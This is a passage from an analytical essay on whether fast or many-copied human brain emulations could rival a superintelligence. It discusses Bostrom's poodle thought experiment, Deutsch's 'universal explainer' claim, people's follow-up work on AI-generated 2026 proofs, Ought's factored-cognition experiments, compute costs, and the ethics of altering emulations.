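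He was less sure about the program. He guessed that it could be short enough to memorise, perhaps a description of a neural network's structure and a simple learning rule. For today's language models, the code that defines a model's structure and training can be short, but the trained model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers. Someone who memorised only the code would also have to do the training by hand. A large training run takes around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At one operation per subjective second, an emulation running a million times faster than a person would need about three trillion years.

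### Twenty poodles

If the argument works for people, it should work for any animal that can learn to follow simple rules. Bostrom made this point by describing how to build a genius out of dogs.

In one thought experiment, a trainer spends a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine. The dogs get input from coloured lights and respond by pushing with a paw. Engineers emulate the poodles on an enormous computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. The instructions are on one side of the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them. The program might be a general learning algorithm or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

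Each dog eventually gets bored and makes mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once. The system therefore takes the most common answer at each step and gives any dog that disagrees a virtual electric shock. If each dog gets one step in a hundred wrong, and their mistakes are independent, at least ten of the twenty will be wrong on the same step only about once in 600 trillion steps.

Vinge had used a dog to make the opposite point, doubting that a thousand years of a dog's life at high speed would add up to any human insight. He and Bostrom could both be right, because Vinge's dog thinks its own thoughts, while Bostrom's poodles carry out someone else's. None of the poodles would know any physics, even if together they rediscovered general relativity.

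Hara Ra (1997), in a reply to Bostrom, joked about a version in which the dogs would not need training. Enough dogs, runways and dishes of food could run a human emulation, with the running dogs standing in for nerve signals and the amount of food in each dish for the strength of a synapse. Few people would say that the dogs understood what the emulation was thinking.

In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equal to a human intellect, and that some kinds of smartness might be out of reach for even very fast human brains. But he added that the distinction between weak superintelligence (a faster human mind) and strong superintelligence (a better one) "may not be clear-cut". He reasoned that a person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything a Turing machine can.

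Bostrom's draft of August 1998 had expressed the same doubt without giving a reason. Six weeks later, in another message, Bostrom gave the reason but added that it might not matter much, because a superintelligence might have so much more processing power, and find better concepts and methods so quickly, that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description.

### One word by hand

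A rough calculation shows how large the practical difference is. A language model with 500 billion parameters does about 10<sup>12</sup> operations for each word it produces, or two per parameter. The table shows how long an emulation would take to do one word's operations by hand, at one per subjective second without breaks.

| Speed-up factor | One word | An answer of 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
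| 1 | 32,000 years | 32 million years |
| 5 | 6,300 years | 6.3 million years |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 32,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 32 years |

The parameters alone would fill 500 million pages at a thousand numbers per page. Printed on both sides, the sheets would make a stack 25 kilometres high, and the emulation would have to go through the whole stack for every word.

The emulation would need a trillion-fold speed-up to produce one word per second. As with the storm forecast, running the program directly on an ordinary computer would take far less computation. Bostrom's argument therefore shows at most that an emulation could match a superintelligence in principle, though this method would take far more time and computation.

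### Following a program without understanding it

It is also doubtful whether the emulation would understand what it had computed. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce fluent answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the man, the book and the room together understand Chinese, though nearly everyone accepts that the man himself does not.

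An emulation that ran a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position. After 12 days it would have one word of the answer and no idea why that word came next. Once it had the complete answer, it could read it, as anyone else could, and might learn something, but having done the calculation would not help it understand the answer.

The emulation would also have to get the program somehow. In principle, it could do this without any insight by trying every possible program until one worked. At a million times human speed and one program per subjective second, it could try every 44-bit program in about seven months. But 44 bits is only about enough to store a five-letter word, and each extra bit doubles the time. Trying every 100-bit program would take about 40 million billion years, and the emulation would still have to recognise the right one.

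A more sensible emulation would study AI and write the program itself, as human researchers are trying to do. It would then have no reason to run the program by hand.

### Direct and indirect reach

Whichever way the emulation got its program, it would have built a superintelligence. The superintelligence's achievements would then be within what Bostrom calls the emulation's indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5* notes that he thought all three forms of superintelligence had the same indirect reach, which might suggest that the differences between them don't matter much.

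But indirect reach is a very generous measure. Einstein's parents had general relativity within their indirect reach, because their son discovered it. So equal indirect reach is no evidence that a fast emulation is close to a superintelligence in ability.

It also leaves out how long the building takes. If an emulation needs ten years to create a quality superintelligence and a rival already has one, the rival has a ten-year lead, which could decide a patent race or a war. Finally, the new system might have different goals from the emulation or give it advice it can't check. The emulation can test a molecule that the system says will cure a disease, but it may have to take a recommendation for a new constitution on trust.

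Two minds with the same indirect reach could therefore be in very different positions. An emulation that can follow a superintelligence's reasoning can work with it, learn from it, and catch at least some of its mistakes. One that can't would be more like a dog that lives with a physicist but can't learn physics. So it matters a good deal whether some explanations are beyond a human mind, however much time it has.

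### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. If he is right, a superintelligence could have more speed and memory than a person but not a deeper kind of understanding, and an emulation with enough speed and memory would be its equal.

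Deutsch compares minds to number systems. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but with ten digits and a rule about position, people can write any whole number. Another system might be more convenient, but it could not write any whole number that this one can't. He thinks minds made a similar jump when humans became able to create explanations, and he knows of no good argument for a further level above that. He guesses that any true AI would be a person in this sense.

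The astronomer Martin Rees takes the opposite view. He points out that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and says some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains in the same way. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper. If they lack something else that no tool could ever supply, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

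Deutsch's dilemma leaves out the possibility that something has a good explanation that people can't grasp. Quantum theory, for example, is a natural explanation even though chimpanzees can't understand it. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that the connection between the brain and consciousness may have a natural explanation that requires concepts human minds cannot form. Deutsch can reply that people, unlike chimpanzees, made the jump to universality. But that assumes there is only one jump to make, which Rees doubts.

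The comparison with numbers doesn't settle this either. A system that can write every whole number still can't write one half until someone adds fractions. A system can therefore be universal for one purpose and still be too limited for another, and its users might not notice the limit until they need to write a fraction.

Above a certain level of computing ability, every machine can run the same programs if it has unlimited memory. This gives Deutsch less support than it might seem to, because no brain or computer has unlimited memory, and running a program is different from creating an explanation. A universal computer runs whatever a programmer gives it, while a universal explainer has to come up with the ideas itself.

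Deutsch would probably say that a shortage of memory is easy to fix, but extra storage doesn't help a mind hold more than four items at once. Some truths may have no short explanation. In certain chess endgames with seven pieces, a computer's list of every position shows that one side can force checkmate in more than 500 moves. A grandmaster can check any of these moves against the list but often can't explain its purpose, and there may be no explanation beyond the list. Deutsch could fairly answer that a superintelligence would have only more room for the long explanation, not a better one. But if it could hold the whole list in mind at once and use it to think about something else, the practical difference would be large.

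In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan sides with Rees. He argues that brains evolved for reproduction, so nobody should expect them to be good at understanding black holes. This proves less than he suggests, because people can do calculus even though brains did not evolve for that either.

Horgan's other example is quantum mechanics. He writes that physicists accept it because its predictions are extraordinarily accurate, even though most of them can't make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe, but Horgan reports that very few physicists find this compelling. The right explanation may be beyond human minds, or physicists may already have it but disagree about which one it is.

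Deutsch's best evidence is that over tens of thousands of years, with little change in their brains, people have gone from stone tools to quantum theory without meeting anything they clearly could not understand. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if some ideas were beyond all humans, nobody could give one as an example.

### People who would never have thought of it

People also differ greatly in what they understand. In the exchange that followed Bostrom's post, Hara Ra quoted Hal Finney, who argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. If that is true, human minds are not equal even in principle, and it would be odd if the cleverest were as good as a mind can get.

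Deutsch's supporters usually reply that most people could learn these theories with enough time, good teachers and strong motivation. This may well be true. The weakest SAT students gained nothing from extra time, but they were given only extra minutes, not years.

It is also less of a coincidence than it seems that the ability to understand anything should appear at about the human level. The first species to cross that threshold would start doing science almost immediately, by the standards of evolution, so it would still be just above the threshold, and some of its members might be below it.

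But Finney's claim was about inventing a theory, which is much harder than learning it. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the finished theory, and needed a friend's help with the mathematics. Physics students now learn the basics in a term. An emulation might be able to understand everything a superintelligence discovered, even if it could discover very little of it alone.

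Bostrom's 1998 message similarly distinguished what a mind knows from how well it can think. He thought a gifted child from ancient Rome who grew up today could do whatever we do, because our main advantage over the Romans is what we have learned. But he thought no amount of education would make a person from our time the equal of a superintelligence. The claim about the Roman child seems safe, but the claim about superintelligence is a prediction, and until recently no one could test even part of it.

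### Can people follow what AI has proved?

In 2026, AI models proved many theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. We can now check whether people can understand these results without having found them themselves. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a demanding standard for understanding. He thinks someone understands a result when it fits in their brain so well that they could regenerate it from the idea (reported in Fortune, 2026).

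On 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It holds that it is computationally intractable to distinguish puzzles where some assignment of values satisfies almost all the rules from puzzles where every assignment breaks almost all of them. It implies that for many practical problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is also intractable.

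The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years, and she told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. One key component was a new and strange recursive code, which she called "alien craziness". To find out what it achieved, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

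Bad writing caused some of this difficulty, which weakens the impression that a superintelligence has left people behind. Moshkovitz complained about irrelevant citations and missing explanations, and still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss, who found new ideas in another of the papers but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read". OpenAI described the collection as raw research data, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*. People were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread.

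### The proof that people rebuilt

Mathematicians have got much further with another result from the same release, on matrix multiplication. The obvious way to multiply two grids of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and decades of further work had lowered the exponent to 2.371177. OpenAI's model proved that the exponent is at most 2.25.

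The original argument is only 13 pages long. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of new methods from the release, notes that the argument is non-constructive, meaning it shows that faster methods exist without producing one. Within four weeks, Pass had built an explicit method that comes as close to 9/4 as one likes (*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, 2026).

Pass's central trick, which generalises one in OpenAI's proof, needs little more than school algebra. Suppose someone wants to multiply a polynomial *A* by each of *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *P*<sub>*c*+1</sub>, but can afford only *c* multiplications. They multiply *A* by *P*<sub>1</sub> − *zP*<sub>2</sub>, by *P*<sub>2</sub> − *zP*<sub>3</sub>, and so on. Then they multiply the results by 1, *z*, *z*<sup>2</sup> and so on, and add them all up. Everything in the middle cancels, which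 leaves

*AP*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sup>*c*</sup>*AP*<sub>*c*+1</sub>

If *c* is large enough, these two products share no powers of *z*, so it is easy to read off *AP*<sub>1</sub> and then work out the others one at a time. Part of one more product also fits into the gap of unused powers between them. So *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 results, though the polynomials become slightly longer.

Pass repeats this in many variables and turns it into a method for multiplying matrices. Its exponent can be anything above

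(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

This is about 2.367 for *c* = 10, already better than the old record, and about 2.261 for *c* = 100. It approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

Within five weeks of the release, other mathematicians had found further ways to understand the result. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, gave their own simpler proof and listed seven other works that had simplified or extended the original. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also proved that no combination of the ingredients in its version of the argument could give a bound better than 9/4.

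Doğan and colleagues also used the idea elsewhere. They isolated one principle from OpenAI's proof, a rule for adding up the contributions of several calculations that share an input, and applied it to a mathematical object that Strassen had studied in 1987. They got an exponent of 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.321, in a few lines. That alone beats everything people had achieved with the standard approach since 1990. By Buzzard's standard, these mathematicians understand the result very well.

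But this also shows that finding an idea is much harder than following one. Strassen's object had been in the literature for 39 years, and the specialists who knew it best had missed a short argument that would have broken the record. A fast emulation of one of them could have worked on the problem for thousands of years. It might have found the missing principle, or it might have kept refining the standard approach.

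The rebuilding was fast partly because Pass had help from AI. He used OpenAI's Codex extensively to study the original proof, learn about the problem and try out constructions, though he says the main ideas were his own. An AI system then produced a Lean version of his proof in a single run. That version has about 3,600 lines, compared with 20,700 for OpenAI's, although OpenAI's includes a lot of general-purpose code.

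People have also simplified or improved on other AI proofs. The Komlós conjecture holds that for any list of vectors, each of length at most one, you can choose a plus or minus sign for each vector so that no coordinate of the total exceeds some fixed number, however long the list. According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), an AI research agent's first proof relied on advanced tools. Mathematicians found that they could do without many of these tools if they didn't need the best possible number, and two of them then found an elementary proof. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, and people substantially improved on its result within weeks, as Quanta Magazine reports.

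### Proofs that people accept without understanding

On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is the true exponent for matrix multiplication, so no exact method can do better. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof starts with a network that sorts a list and checks neighbouring entries for repeats. A smaller exponent would allow many such networks to be compressed into one. Aaronson was surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2. By early December, mathematicians had had the proof for less than two weeks, so it was too early to expect the kind of rebuilding they did for the October result.

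The length of a superintelligence's arguments may be a bigger obstacle to understanding them than their strangeness. In October, an OpenAI model solved half of the Yang–Mills problem by showing that the equations behind much of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists checked whether the Lean version corresponded to the right problem and said they were satisfied that it did, but they said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

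With Lean, a person can reasonably read only the statement of a theorem and leave the computer to check the steps. But people can then know that a theorem is true without knowing why. An emulation might be limited to this kind of knowledge for much of what a superintelligence discovered. It would at least have time to read the proofs. At ten subjective minutes per line, working without breaks, it would need about 19 subjective years to read a million lines, which would take a week at a thousand times human speed.

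There is little sign that anything in the Yang–Mills proof is beyond human minds. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, people lacked enough working time, which a fast emulation would have.

But all these proofs are an easy test of Deutsch's claim, because the models learned mathematics from human writing and answered questions that people had asked. Even the matrix proof used a framework that Strassen invented in the 1980s. Proofs by a superintelligence that had spent a few thousand subjective years developing its own mathematics might be much harder to follow.

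## What could many copies do that one fast mind could not?

A fast emulation is still one person, with one education and one way of approaching a problem. Engineers could also copy it. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that a copy needs no upbringing or training, because it starts with everything the original knows. Sotala notes that a human child usually takes two or three decades to become productive.

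Copying spreads the cost of training across many workers. If an emulation spends ten subjective years learning a new field, at $8,000 per subjective hour, its training costs about $700 million. If engineers then make 20,000 copies, the training costs $35,000 per copy, which is less than the cost of running one copy for five subjective hours.

Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who is offered a loan to pay for a copy of herself. She might accept such loans repeatedly if each copy could repay its loan from its wages and still have a life worth living. Hanson expected wages to fall until no emulated lawyer would work for less, by which time many contract lawyers might be copies of the same woman. He also suggested copying whole teams whose members work well together. All this depends on cheap hardware, since a contract lawyer's wages would not cover hardware costing $8,000 an hour.

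### Copies with a shared goal

Large human groups often cooperate badly because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Sotala suggests that copies with the same goals could avoid this problem, and that they would misunderstand each other less because they share concepts. But copies start to differ as soon as they have different experiences, and Hanson thought that some families of copies would be very loyal while others would fight constantly.

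Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for shared aims. Such a group would readily replace tired members with rested snapshots, which Shulman guesses might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour.

For longer jobs, Shulman proposes taking the snapshot after the emulation has studied the problem. For example, an emulated engineer might spend three weeks reading about a collapsed bridge, and then 500 copies could each investigate one possible cause. Every copy would start rested and remember the background. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls copies made for a single short task "spurs".

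Nobody knows how to combine the new memories of 500 copies in one brain afterwards, so the copies would have to write reports. If each report took ten minutes to read, one emulation would need 83 hours to read them all.

Shulman also suggests that engineers could teach thousands of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them, and start the next round from the best one. Schools can't do this because they can't teach the same child twice from the same starting point.

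These methods would delete enormous numbers of short-lived minds. Some people might see a deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, since a near-identical copy carries on, while others would see it as a death. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a similar case, where a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly more thought the person survives than thought the person dies.

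### A thousand copies or a thousand times the speed

One emulation running at a thousand times human speed does a thousand years of thinking in a year, and so does a team of a thousand copies running at human speed. In her reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace argues that the fast mind can do anything the team can, at least as well. The team has to divide up the work and spend time communicating, and no member can finish a task sooner than an ordinary person.

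The difference between one fast emulation and many copies is greatest when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas, each takes a year to find, and nobody can start looking for one until they have the previous one. The fast emulation would finish in less than four days. A thousand copies might take almost ten years, although they could finish sooner if one of them happened to find each idea early.

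Grace mentions a possible exception, that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that one fast system could also use different approaches at different times. This is only partly convincing for a human mind. Someone who has worked on a problem for fifty years can't approach it as a newcomer, and a second career wouldn't change their temperament. Engineers could instead save an emulation at age 25 and train one copy in biology, another in statistics and a third in law.

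The copies would also have a thousand brains in which to store what they learn. If a human memory fills up after a few centuries of study, the fast emulation would reach that point within months, while each copy would have added at most a year of learning. Hanson thought emulations might go mad or become less able to learn after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years. If so, he suggested, only backups saved at a younger age would be worth training.

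Existing chips might run an emulation at about five times human speed, but communication delays make it hard to go much faster. Running a thousand emulations at that speed would take 20 million chips instead of 20,000, but no new technology beyond what the first one needs. Early gains beyond the fivefold speedup would therefore probably come mostly from running more copies.

### The same blind spot a thousand times

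Hanson expected large families of copies to do well in trades such as contract law, where clients value a standard service with a known reputation. He thought they might do worse in creative work because they would think too much alike.

Suppose a problem needs an idea that only one researcher in a hundred would ever have. A team of 500 different researchers would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one who would have it. If the team is 500 copies of one researcher picked at random, the chance could be as low as 1 percent, because either all the copies would have the idea or none would. The copies would do better if luck also played a part, since one of them might happen to read a paper that prompts the idea.

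Shared errors also make it less useful to ask many copies for their opinion. If *n* judges each estimate a quantity, and any two of their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two, and adding another million copies would hardly help. Nobody knows what the correlation would be for copies of a person. It would presumably fall if they had different training, but some of their blind spots might come from parts of the brain that training doesn't change much.

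A better remedy is to scan more people. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand originals, which would still be a varied group. Scanning a brain might cost a billion dollars or more, but a team would pay this only once per person. Running 20,000 emulations would cost almost as much every hour.

### Hard problems in short turns

Shulman's short-lived copies raise the question of whether people can solve a hard problem when each works on it only briefly. Ought, a research non-profit, tested this with human volunteers. It was studying "factored cognition", the practice of breaking a hard thinking task into small parts that people can do without knowing the whole, and it hoped eventually to have AI systems do the parts.

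Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten people each. In most sessions, participants worked on SAT reading questions. Each person saw one small part of a question, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass smaller questions to others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups finished only a few, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

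In a second experiment, programmers worked in relay on maths puzzles that one person could solve in about 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far, then handed over to someone new. Ought counted 281 turns on 40 problems, which produced only four solutions.

This result is less bad than it looks, because the turns totaled an average of 70 minutes per problem, and one person might have needed at least that long for many of the puzzles. Ought also notes that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone.

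But extra time didn't always help. The longest chain had 41 turns, or almost seven hours of work, and still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. On other problems, people spent a whole turn reading their predecessors' notes. One participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that needed no knowledge of the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

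Ought then switched from solving problems in pieces to checking answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task had required "extremely large trees of work". In the new experiments, two experts read a music review and gave competing answers to a question about it, one honestly and one trying to mislead. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers, and could ask follow-up questions that other judges settled in the same way. These trees also grew too large. One had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months.

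A simpler version had modest success. Ought (2020) asked experts to make claims about film reviews and support them with short arguments. About half the arguments were for false claims. Separate judges each saw one step of an argument and estimated whether it was valid, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. This gave the right verdict on 69 percent of claims, compared with 55 percent when judges saw the claim alone. However, Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, and three other settings it reported gave 55, 59 and 67 percent.

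Some errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judges saw quotes in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and took the words literally. The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one had graduated from college, but no short quote made this clear.

Splitting works much better when a task divides cleanly. In the puzzle *Towers of Hanoi*, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed a version with more than a million steps. The system gave each step to several model runs, took a vote, and threw out suspicious answers. Without these checks, an error rate of 1 percent per step would probably have made it fail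 within the first few hundred moves. None of the models had to understand the whole solution, because a simple rule gives the right move in any position, whereas no such rule exists for finding a new theory in physics.

Ought's experiments put teams under harsher conditions than copies would face. Its relay players were often strangers who arrived knowing nothing about the problem, while Shulman's copies would remember everything the original had learned before the snapshot and could work for months if necessary. The results are therefore much weaker evidence against teams of copies than against splitting difficult thinking into very short contributions from people who can't see the whole problem.

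### Twenty thousand emulations against ten thousand experts

A team of emulations could in principle count as one superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues count millions of instances working in parallel as a single artificial superintelligence, as long as the whole system meets their standard.

That standard involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Even at the low end, ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 person-years. Doing that much work in one year would take 20,000 emulations running at five times human speed. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100 chips, together they would need 400 million. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, imply that the world would have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, a tenth of the number needed.

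This assumes that emulations work the same hours as people, about 2,000 a year. They could work longer, especially if fresh copies replaced tired ones. The table shows the savings from longer hours, with chips rented at $2 an hour.

| Hours worked per subjective year | Emulations needed | H100s needed | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, like the experts | 20,000 | 400 million | $7.0 trillion |
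| 5,840, or 16 hours every day | 6,800 | 137 million | $2.4 trillion |
| 8,760, with no breaks at all | 4,600 | 91 million | $1.6 trillion |

Even if it took no breaks, the team would need more than twice as many H100s as are forecast for the end of 2026, and most of the 100 million forecast for the end of 2027. A group of fifty thousand experts would need five times as many as the team.

The team would need the same total number of chips if each emulation's speed changed in proportion to its chip count. If engineers deleted enough weak synapses to fit an emulation on 10,000 chips, each chip would have twice as many neurons to update, and the emulation would run at 2.5 times human speed instead of five. The team would then need twice as many emulations, but still 400 million chips. If each emulation instead took 40,000 chips, the total would double to 800 million, unless the extra chips let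 it run at ten times human speed. Simpler neurons or better chips would reduce the total more.

A team at five times human speed also gets only five subjective years before the deadline, while the experts get ten. This matters for work that has to be done in order, such as mastering a subject and then spending years on one of its hardest problems. Team members could make up the difference by working 16 hours a day, which would give each of them about 29,000 hours over the five years, compared with 20,000 for each expert. But neither long hours nor extra copies would shorten an experiment that takes ten years to run.

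### Problems that more workers don't solve

Even if the emulations put in as many hours of work as the experts, they would match the experts' output only if they used that time equally well. They would also start with far fewer specialties unless engineers had scanned thousands of people. Matching the experts would still not be enough, because Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform them reliably.

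Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with the best that people could achieve on each task, whether as one outstanding individual or as a group of the ideal size. This allows for tasks on which extra people don't help, where 20,000 emulations would do no better than the best one of them.

There is some evidence that science gets much less from each extra worker than it used to. Commenting on Grace's guide, Phil Goetz estimated from four lists of major advances that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so the total number of advances had stayed roughly the same. Goetz blamed poor organisation, because scientists can read and act on only a small part of what others produce. Copies with shared goals might organise themselves better, but they would have just as much to read.

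Other commenters thought that scientists had made the easy discoveries first. One described working on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, where the first experiments were simple and each later one was much harder. This commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That doubt seems justified, and Goetz's count may be misleading, because a major advance today depends on many smaller ones that would not appear on his lists. Even so, if either explanation is right, 20,000 emulations would probably achieve far less than 20,000 times as much as one.

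Some problems may need an idea that the available workers are unlikely to have. For example, specialists missed the short argument about matrix multiplication, and thousands of copies of them might all have missed it too.

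## Could an emulation be changed to think better, not only faster?

Speeding up an emulation or making thousands of copies doesn't change its talents or blind spots. If a problem needs an idea that this kind of mind rarely has, engineers could try to change the mind itself. They might adjust its neurons slightly, add more, or build a part that no human brain has.

Sotala points out that a mind has to understand its own design well enough to know which changes make sense. This would be harder for an emulation than for an AI designed to be easy to modify. A scan records how a brain's neurons connect, but not what each connection is for.

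### Simulated drugs

The mildest changes would imitate existing drugs. Caffeine, for example, keeps people awake by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during the day. A real drug spreads through the whole brain and takes hours to wear off. In an emulation, a receptor's strength is a number, so engineers could lower it in only one region and restore it a second later.

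Even with this precision, the gains might be small. The nicotine spray that helped the weakest performers impaired the strongest, which suggests that some brain settings are already close to optimal in able people. Evolution has also had a long time to adjust these settings, so if slightly stronger receptors made everyone cleverer without drawbacks, most people would probably have them already.

Human brains evolved within the limits of what a body could support. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. An emulation has neither limit, so the most promising changes may be ones that a body could not support.

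Genetic changes would be harder to imitate, because many of the genes that affect intelligence do so while the brain is growing. Adding them to an adult emulation would not rewire it. Engineers would have to simulate a brain developing from infancy, which nobody knows how to do, and the result would be a new person rather than an improved version of the person they scanned.

### Trying changes on copies

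Engineers could look for useful changes by trial and error. Shulman suggests selecting the best altered copies and deleting the failures, just as one might select among copies with different educations.

Small gains would be easier to detect in identical copies than in different people. Suppose a change adds one point to an emulation's IQ, and its score varies between tests with a standard deviation of five points. Engineers would need about 400 altered and 400 unaltered copies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. In a trial with different people, whose scores have a standard deviation of 15, they would need about 3,500 in each group.

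If each test took two subjective hours at $8,000 an hour, running the 400 altered copies would cost $6.4 million. If only one change in a hundred helped, each extra point would cost $640 million, though engineers could reduce this by abandoning the worst changes after testing a few copies.

A two-hour test would also miss harm that takes years to appear. Sotala suggests testing the copies over a longer period, but running each copy for ten subjective years would cost about $700 million. At five times human speed, the test would take two years of outside time.

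The method also has a serious ethical problem. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies mentally ill or less able to think. If emulations are conscious, engineers would be deliberately giving brain damage to thousands of people.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that an accurate emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and they keep saying they feel normal. It seems unlikely that one tiny replacement would switch off their consciousness, or that it would gradually fade while they noticed nothing. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout. Some philosophers disagree because they think only living things can be conscious, but nobody could rule out that the damaged copies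 were suffering.

The original person might agree to the experiments before engineers made the copies, and each copy would remember agreeing. But volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw, and a badly damaged copy might be unable to ask to stop. Engineers could store failed copies instead of deleting them, in case someone later found a way to repair them, though this would not undo anything the copies had already suffered. At 2017 prices, the hard drives for one copy would cost roughly $150,000 to $240,000, about as much as running it for four to six hours.

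### Bigger brains

Adding neurons is a larger change than adjusting them. People with bigger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. They think the true figure is probably lower, because researchers reported stronger correlations more often than weak ones.

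IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10 percent, score 3.6 points higher on average. If the trend continued, a brain of twice the average size would add 36 points. No healthy person has a brain that large, so nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

Genetic studies suggest that brain size affects intelligence. They compare people who inherited different versions of genes that influence brain size, which is a little like a randomised experiment. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* that a larger surface area in one region behind the forehead raises intelligence. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* reports a similar result for whole-brain volume, although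 different gene variants gave inconsistent estimates. The same genes might also improve the brain in other ways, so size may not explain the whole effect.

Men also have considerably larger brains than women on average, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that their average intelligence differs very little, if at all. Other features of the brain must make up for the difference in size.

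Nobody has found a single brain feature that explains why some people are so much more able than others. In *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used scans of more than 38,000 people to measure the thickness, area and other features of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at almost 300,000 points. They found only weak links with general mental ability, the strongest of which was 0.17 on a scale similar to that of a correlation.

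Two people's brains can have much the same design even though one person struggles with fractions and the other invents new mathematics. Education and interest explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from many small differences in brain structure that add up. An average emulation might therefore be able to improve a lot while keeping a human brain. But this range ends at the most able people who have ever lived, and engineers could get much of this improvement more easily by scanning an exceptional mathematician.

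### From chimpanzee to human

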